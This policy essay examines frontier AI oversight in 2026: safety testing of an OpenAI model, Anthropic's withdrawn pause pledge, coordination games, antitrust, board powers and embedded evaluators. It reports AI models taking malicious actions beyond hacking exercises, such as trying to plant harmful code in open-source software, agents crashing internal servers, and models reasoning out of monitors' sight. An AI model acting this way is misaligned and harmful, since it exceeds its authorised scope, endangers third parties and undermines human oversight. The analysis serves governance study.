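Outside testers learned a good deal before the release, beyond Irregular's hacking results. Astra's scores on two versions of a virology test were the highest yet recorded by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Four private firms attacked Astra's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. AISI found that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was about four minutes, so a monitor has less reasoning to read with Astra.

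AISI had also found more worrying behaviour in simulated hacking exercises where the internet seemed to be open by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions beyond the exercise, such as trying to slip harmful code into open-source software that other people use. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number of runs with such actions fell to 2 of 500. No real system was at risk, and AISI was still running experiments to interpret the result when Astra went on sale.

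On 28 September, AISI published its finding that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, had described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two statements rest on different tests, so both can be true, but only the favourable comparison was public when customers got the model. Six days after the release, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

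AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) came out 89 days after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, when GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale too. It supported OpenAI's earlier Critical rating. If OpenAI had rated Astra too low, customers would have had the model for about three months before this test revealed the error.

A staged release can limit that danger. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organisations got Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow "in the coming days". That gap is too short for much new testing. A more useful restriction limited Astra's strongest hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI also restarted a large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating. It had been holding the run back, and restarted it only after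 new security requirements were in place.

### Making the developer prove it

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must argue that the model is safe enough for a stated use. AISI has published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive hacking ability, and an example safety case based on safeguards against misuse.

Larch, the invented developer, might begin by claiming that releasing Larch 5 will not noticeably increase the risk of serious cyberattacks. Larch 5 solved 64 per cent of the hacking tasks, so Larch would struggle to argue that the model hacks too poorly to matter. It therefore has to show that its safeguards work. This means defending the smaller claims that the model refuses forbidden requests, that monitors notice when a user splits such a request across conversations, and that staff can repair a new weakness quickly. Each claim needs evidence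 and a statement of what it assumes. The flaw that the evaluators found on day 24 disproves the claim about split requests, so the whole case fails until Larch repairs the flaw, and nobody has to prove that Larch 5 is dangerous for this to happen.

In a safety case, an unfinished test leaves a claim without support. If OpenAI had relied on monitors to catch Astra misbehaving, it would have had to explain why AISI's incomplete tests did not matter or wait for them to finish, depending on the default for unfinished reviews. A developer must also explain why a perfect score on an easy test supports its claim. OpenAI already does part of this. For Astra, it wrote an internal Safeguards Report that informed the decision to release, and it gave the public a summary without the details useful to attackers.

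Critics say a safety case can turn into advocacy. The company that wants to sell the model chooses the claims and the evidence, and its staff know which conclusion their managers hope for. A board may also trust a long, orderly document more than its contents justify. If reviewers check only that every claim has some evidence, they may approve a case whose most important claim is missing.

A developer or regulator can appoint reviewers to attack a safety case and judge them by the weaknesses they find. OpenAI told the four firms that attacked Astra's safeguards which layer had blocked each attempt, which ordinary customers do not see. The firms' failure to find a serious jailbreak is therefore stronger evidence than a month of customer use without one would be. But OpenAI set the criteria for what counted as serious, and the firms were testing safeguards, which are only one part of the argument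 for release. Reviewers of a full safety case would also need to question its assumptions and look for missing claims, and would struggle to do that in the three days Apollo had. Developers could give them more time by sharing the case in parts during training, so that only the final results and any late repairs would need checking just before release.

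## Do promises to stop hold when rivals carry on?

A company that promises to stop if its safeguards fall behind has a strong incentive to abandon that promise when a rival is close. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026 without ever pausing under it.

### How Anthropic's commitment changed

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) matched each level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to apply the safeguards. Staff would test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and at least every three months. The tests would give an early warning, leaving room for a further sixfold increase in effective computing power before the real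 danger point. If a model triggered this warning and the next level's security was not ready, training would stop. If a model had already crossed the danger point, staff would lock down its weights and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that catastrophic risks from other companies' models did not make such risks from its own acceptable. It allowed for an exception in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but even then it would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the UK government, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the policy.

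In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic widened this exception in the second version of its policy. By May 2025 the wording was in footnote 17. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

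Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose the chance to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore relied on its power to amend the policy rather than on its escape clause, which depended on what a rival did.

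| Version | When Anthropic must stop or delay | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Safeguards for the next level are not ready | Almost none, short of an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Required safeguards are missing and no interim measure is good enough | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Two cases, both limited to models that could double the pace of AI progress | Decides whether any duty to delay exists |
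| 3.4, July 2026 | The same two cases | The same, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in others |

An appendix on competitors sets out the two cases in which Anthropic must delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic also promises "a significant effort" to match any better safeguard that a rival has adopted at similar cost, but it need not delay anything in the meantime.

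This leaves out the situation that first worried Anthropic, in which a careless rival is close behind. It also leaves out rivals whose safety Anthropic cannot judge. That may be the usual situation, since the company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. Both duties to delay require clear or strong evidence, so the default is to carry on when the evidence is poor. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but every company already had that freedom.

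### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had expected the thresholds to work as alarms that would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. Meanwhile, US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest security standards alone. The research organisation RAND had described protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training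 AI models".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it partly because the old promise put pressure on judgment inside the company. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have faced a pause that he thought could last years. He felt great pressure to conclude that models fell below those thresholds, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. He also doubts that a lone pause would work as a warning. He thinks that while the evidence was unclear, outsiders would consider Anthropic deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but he does not trust anyone to define them well enough in advance for a binding promise.

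The judgments were getting harder. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one. In the company's favour, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, and Karnofsky had been pressing for the rewrite since February 2025. But Anthropic will have trouble convincing outsiders that the timing was innocent, because it removed the threshold when it could barely show that its model was below it.

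Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had always thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they prefer an open retreat to a promise it would not keep, or to use of the escape clause, which would have given the company a reason to understate its share of the risk. They consider the new Risk Reports and Roadmap important, though both still rely mostly on Anthropic's account of itself. They also say that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards for future models, which it could lower if rivals were careless, and now starts with weaker ones, which it will raise if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

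They still see a real drawback in losing the pause. A company that stops selling or training gives up something valuable, so others have reason to believe it when it says there is danger. If the company instead acknowledges high risk in a Risk Report and justifies going ahead, it is unlikely to get the same reaction. They also fear that other developers will follow Anthropic in retreating from the pause without also publishing Risk Reports. They add that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should by its own logic be pushing harder for regulation.

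Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and so made later agreements harder to trust. He has evidence that Anthropic's staff encouraged a strict reading of the policy. When a critic complained that it did not say when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Hubinger says he claimed only that the policy set clear conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them.

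The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company to accept that it broke a promise and to bear the consequences. Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic announced the change early instead of rewriting the policy just before a release. His strongest complaint is that under version 3.0, Anthropic may be the first to cross a threshold. The old footnote let it relax its safeguards once a rival had crossed one or was about to.

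Anthropic had always kept the right to amend the policy with its board's approval, so it broke none of its rules. But it had used the word "commit", recommended the pause to a government as the policy's main feature and let its staff describe it as binding. People who took the company at its word have a fair complaint. The old policy did some good, since Anthropic credits it with making teams build the ASL-3 safeguards that the company switched on in May 2025. The company said those safeguards came at reasonable cost, and it withdrew the promise when it expected the next set to cost far more.

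### Escape clauses at other developers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also lets the company adjust its own safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

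Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is looser. The company wrote that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This wording sets no minimum and does not oblige the company to announce anything. Meta's "commercially practicable" limit on security could have a similar effect, because a rival's launch could easily change what Meta considers practicable.

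OpenAI's clause is the best of these because it limits how far the company can lower its safeguards in response to a rival: they must stay more protective than the rival's. If two companies both had this clause, neither could use the other as an excuse to keep lowering its own safeguards. But the limit depends on the rival's safeguards, and if the rival has none, the clause requires very little. Each company also judges for itself whether its clause applies, and it would do so just after a competitor's launch, when it knows little about that competitor's safeguards and has a strong interest in thinking them poor.

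METR, which helped devise scaling policies in 2023, suggested a tougher condition. A developer that went ahead because of its rivals would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Few executives would want to sign that statement, so they probably wouldn't use the clause until they believed the statement was true.

### A game with two companies

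A simple two-player game shows why a promise to stop unilaterally is fragile, even when everyone would like the race to slow. Larch, the invented developer, and its one rival, Birch, each decide whether to pause or continue. The illustrative numbers rate each outcome, first for Larch and then for Birch.

| | Birch pauses | Birch continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Larch pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Larch continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

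If Birch pauses, Larch gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If Birch continues, Larch gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Larch therefore does better by continuing whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. So both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by pausing together.

An escape clause lets Larch start again if Birch carries on, so Larch avoids the payoff of 0. But the clause does nothing to get Birch to pause. If each company waits for evidence that the other has stopped, neither stops and both stay at a payoff of 1.

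Now suppose Birch and Larch agree to pause together. If a company breaks the agreement, an inspector catches it with probability *p*, and it then loses *F*, a penalty measured in the same units as the payoffs. While Birch keeps the agreement, Larch gets 3 by keeping it too and an average of 4 − *pF* by breaking it. Larch therefore does at least as well by keeping the agreement when *pF* is at least 1. With a penalty of 5, the inspector has to catch at least 20 per cent of violations. With a penalty of 2, the inspector has to catch at least 50 per cent, and with a penalty below 1, even certain detection is not enough. Anthropic's promise in 2023 had no inspector with power to punish. The penalty for breaking it was lost trust, which the company decided to accept in February 2026.

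The model treats the decision as a single event, but companies release AI models repeatedly. If Larch breaks the agreement, it gains 1 now, but if Birch then refuses ever to pause again, Larch loses 2 in every later round. That threat alone is enough to deter Larch if there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round. It fails when a company believes the current lead will be decisive, for instance because its next model will build all the later ones. Agreements to pause are therefore weakest when AI research is close to fully automated, which is the point where Anthropic's remaining duties to delay begin.

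These numbers also depend on both companies seeing the stakes alike. Karnofsky argues that the prisoner's dilemma does not describe today's industry, because some companies near the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If Birch thinks the dangers are exaggerated and values a joint pause at 1.5 instead of 3, *pF* has to reach 2.5 before Birch will keep the agreement. With a penalty of 5, that means catching half of all violations. If inspectors sometimes accuse honest companies, the agreement is even harder to sustain, because companies that keep it also risk punishment.

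With several developers in several countries, one that refuses to join can spoil the agreement for the rest. Companies also differ in how far ahead they are, and a clear leader can pause for a while without losing much. The table leaves out the people who would suffer from a catastrophe. If the companies counted that harm in full, a joint pause might be worth far more than 3 and racing far less than 1.

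### Attempts to stop together

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a procedure for joint restraint:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work on it.
3. The other developers hear of the result and pause related work too.
4. They study the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Each resumes only after it meets agreed safety thresholds.

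They described four ways to run it. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire the same auditor, or obey a law. In the game, a shared auditor mainly raises *p*, and a law can raise *F* as well. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But respondents faced no pressure from rivals when they answered, and no group of leading developers has publicly adopted the scheme.

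The idea returned in 2026 with much more powerful backers. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that the company, valued at $965 billion, had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public days earlier. Anthropic said it would support a slowdown only if its global peers agreed and there was a means of enforcement, much as it had made its own policy conditional in February.

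On 28 July employees of the leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures that day, including Amodei's. A day later, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported over 1,200. The letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, warns that automated research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems it produces. It says every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing progress.

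The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that the letter's signatories were asking for the ability to brake, not for a pause. Some signatories wanted more. Axios quoted Leo Gao of OpenAI comparing an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and calling for coordination to slow the race. Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. Signing did not commit anyone to delaying a model, and the letter is best read as a request for someone to build the inspector in the game.

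Five state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California then asked the companies not to wait. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate together and outsiders could verify. They published it on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

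Later that month Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed the call, as Axios recounted in *AI leaders beg* (2026). But the companies then announced no common trigger, shared auditor or joint pause. Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait before a new model may work on its successor. OpenAI halted training after security incidents and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, at some cost, but it made those decisions alone and because of faults in its own systems and models. By November Amodei was outlining legislation.

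### The antitrust problem

US antitrust law gives companies a reason to be careful about agreeing with rivals to hold back. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is among the clearest violations. If four companies agree to release fewer or weaker models, customers may get less for their money, whatever the companies' motives.

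Good intentions are a poor defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from bidding competitively and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers would have a better argument if they agreed on a safety standard and left each company free to compete within it. An agreement to hold back all models above some level, whatever their safeguards, looks much more like the engineers' ban.

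On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Executives can express the same opinion in public without having agreed on anything, so the plaintiffs will probably need more evidence than those statements. Even a weak case can lead a company's lawyers to advise against meeting a rival to discuss when to stop.

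Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Altman replied that safety work does not need to wait for one. Both have a point, because the legal risk depends on what the companies want to do. Each company can publish test methods, report incidents and pause its own training without an agreement with the others. The legal risk is larger if they agree on how long they will all pause.

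An exemption from antitrust law would give the most certainty. The Defense Production Act sets a precedent by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored. Medical suppliers used such an agreement during the Covid-19 pandemic. But an exemption would let a few very large companies discuss their plans in private, and they could use those discussions to protect their prices or keep out smaller rivals. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

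Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to withdraw. Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department, which may reply that it does not intend to challenge it. But such a letter does not bind private plaintiffs, who can claim triple damages and who filed the September lawsuit. Guidance could therefore make companies comfortable with shared tests and incident reports, and perhaps with a common auditor who reports to each of them separately. It would give them much less protection for a joint pause with agreed dates. For such a pause, they would need an exemption that requires officials to attend their meetings and a record to be published, or a law that orders each company to stop, which would not depend on an agreement between them.

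## Who can overrule a company's management?

Rival developers have trouble stopping together, so it matters whether anyone can stop a single company when its managers want to go ahead. Formally, the board of directors can, because it can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

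In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. It owed its duty to humanity, not to investors, and the investors had no vote on its members. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors, who needed no one else's permission, dismissed Altman and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board. They said they dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman then resigned.

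But the directors controlled only Altman's job, not the money, computers and staff that OpenAI depended on. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, supplied the computers and held rights to OpenAI's technology. The dismissal also put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares to investors, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. On Monday, Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research group, and jobs for colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. The directors could not stand by their decision without losing most of the company, and late on Tuesday they agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four who had dismissed him left the board.

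The four directors had made their position worse by explaining so little. Microsoft heard the news minutes before the public did, and employees never got an example of what Altman had concealed. The directors may not have had much evidence to give. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A board will struggle to prove that the chief executive is withholding information if it relies on the chief executive to provide it.

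The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for OpenAI and concluded that the board had acted within its authority, that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. The episode is therefore limited evidence of what would happen if a board held back a dangerous model. Delaying one model threatens the value of employees' shares much less than removing the chief executive does, so fewer people have a reason to fight it. An order to stop for a year would probably face the same opponents.

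Developers have since added narrower checks. One is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

| Check | Power over a release | What it can see | Who appoints and pays | Has it blocked anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt it | Board papers and safety information | The nonprofit's board appoints; the company must supply resources | Two formal requests for delay |
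| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Mostly indirect, by choosing directors | Risk Reports and regular briefings | Trustees choose their successors and hold no shares | No public case |
| Embedded evaluators | None, but can publish findings | Internal systems, within an agreed scope | The developer chooses; funding varies | No public case |
| Employees who report a danger | None | Whatever their work shows them | The developer | Not directly |

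### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured conditions before the restructuring went ahead. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee can therefore stop a release that management approved in full compliance with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company's directors must also disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security issues.

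The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything further they learn about safety and security. He is therefore better informed than the directors were in 2023, although most of his information still comes from the company.

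In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, called this encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. Without knowing how long the delays lasted or how much they hurt the company, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has ever obstructed something management badly wanted. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra does not settle this, because OpenAI presented it as the company's own choice (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

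Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the means to do its job. Its members are part-time, and there is no public sign that they have dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. When the group wrote in early September 2026, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines which decisions count as "safety and security" issues. The nonprofit also has a conflict of interest, because its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion and would probably lose value if the committee blocked an important model.

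The Hugging Face break-in shows how much the committee depends on what people tell it. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed its evaluations three days later. The committee's remit covers development as well as release, so it could have asked questions at either point, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told it. OpenAI later assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

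Christiano, an expert on how AI systems might escape human control, has since joined the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. Christiano may be that director, since he announced only a seat on the nonprofit's board. He wants the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and the committee's unexplained delays do not yet meet that standard.

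### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Christiano was once a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which works differently. Its main power is to elect and remove directors, including a majority of the board. Trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, so they do not gain if it releases a profitable model. But in most cases they cannot veto a model's release themselves. They would have to choose directors who would overrule the chief executive, or replace directors who would not, and that could take too long to stop a release planned for next week. The exception is that the trust must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals' risks.

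In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust more access to information. The trust may now request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of external reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. A handful of trustees cannot test a frontier model themselves, so access to independent experts may be more useful to them than another formal vote. Requiring approval also makes it harder for Anthropic to choose a reviewer it expects to be lenient. But management still proposes the reviewers, and they comment only after the executives have decided.

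Shareholders also have a way round the trustees. Anthropic set up the trust with a failsafe that lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This was sensible because the arrangement was experimental and trustees can make bad decisions too. But it means Anthropic's shareholders could in principle vote to change the rules, while OpenAI's investors had no vote in 2023 and had to rely on threats. Shareholders may be more tempted to use this power when the company sells shares to the public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A long pause would put much of that at risk.

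There is no public case of the trust blocking a model or removing a director. That may mean Anthropic's managers have never needed overruling, or that the trustees have not tried.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They committed themselves to four layers of control:

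1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

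The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei called it "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were already "accepting responsibility", according to Basu.

It gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a release. Even the board committee's job is to oversee, receive reports and see that problems get fixed, which is vaguer than the OpenAI committee's explicit power to halt. The auditor only assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", in the wording quoted by Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Suppose Larch, the invented developer, decides to monitor one conversation in a hundred,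 and its software does so. An auditor could honestly pass the control even if it misses almost every attack.

A board committee's independence also depends on who controls the shareholders' votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders together hold a majority at its parent company, Alphabet. Directors at both companies can overrule management only as long as these shareholders tolerate it.

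The fourth layer could still make warnings harder to ignore. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore signs of serious trouble. Once the committee has received an auditor's report, its members can no longer claim they did not know about the problems it describes.

### Evaluators inside the company

External evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release, when it was nearly finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Safety also depends heavily on the company's own practices, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and an evaluator cannot learn about these practices by questioning the model.

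Amodei and Altman both promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, then set out the terms they thought necessary in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, speak privately with staff and go straight to the board. Under these terms, companies could redact published findings only temporarily and only for reasons such as security or customers' privacy. The signatories also wanted evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits.

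By 15 October, Anthropic had begun giving this kind of access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine that material and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, so the value of the arrangement depends partly on how narrowly it uses that right.

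OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at training, testing and internal use, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its team will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

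NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a programme that appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, and points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He is still glad of the pilot, because nobody forced OpenAI to do it and he thinks the four organisations are good choices.

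Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right matters most when evaluators report no problems, because it lets readers see whether the evaluators looked everywhere or were kept out of areas where problems were likely.

None of these evaluators can stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, that evaluators try to verify or disprove them, and that the results be published. A developer could ignore a general warning more easily than a published finding that one of its claims was false. But it could still go ahead with the release unless a body with the power to halt it, such as OpenAI's committee, acted on the finding.

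### Who pays the evaluator?

An evaluator paid by the developer has reason to worry that a harsh report will lose it the next contract. Even without a bribe, it may choose a gentler test or describe an ambiguous result favorably.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in a two-year experiment, published in 2013, on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly selected half of the factories, assigned them auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 per cent less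 likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the improvement cannot be attributed to the central fund alone. Pollution readings are also easier to repeat than judgments about whether an AI model is deceptive.

For AI, the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories would ban payment that depends on the findings and require funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report. They would also bar evaluators from having other significant business with the developer. This could exclude Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic is using as an evaluator, because Accenture also helps clients adopt Anthropic's models. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

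METR has traditionally refused payment for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on the developer, because it needs permission to enter the building and use the developer's systems, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the arrangement. A central fund would not solve this unless someone other than the developer also decided which evaluators get access.

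### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees often know about a problem before any board member or evaluator does. According to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

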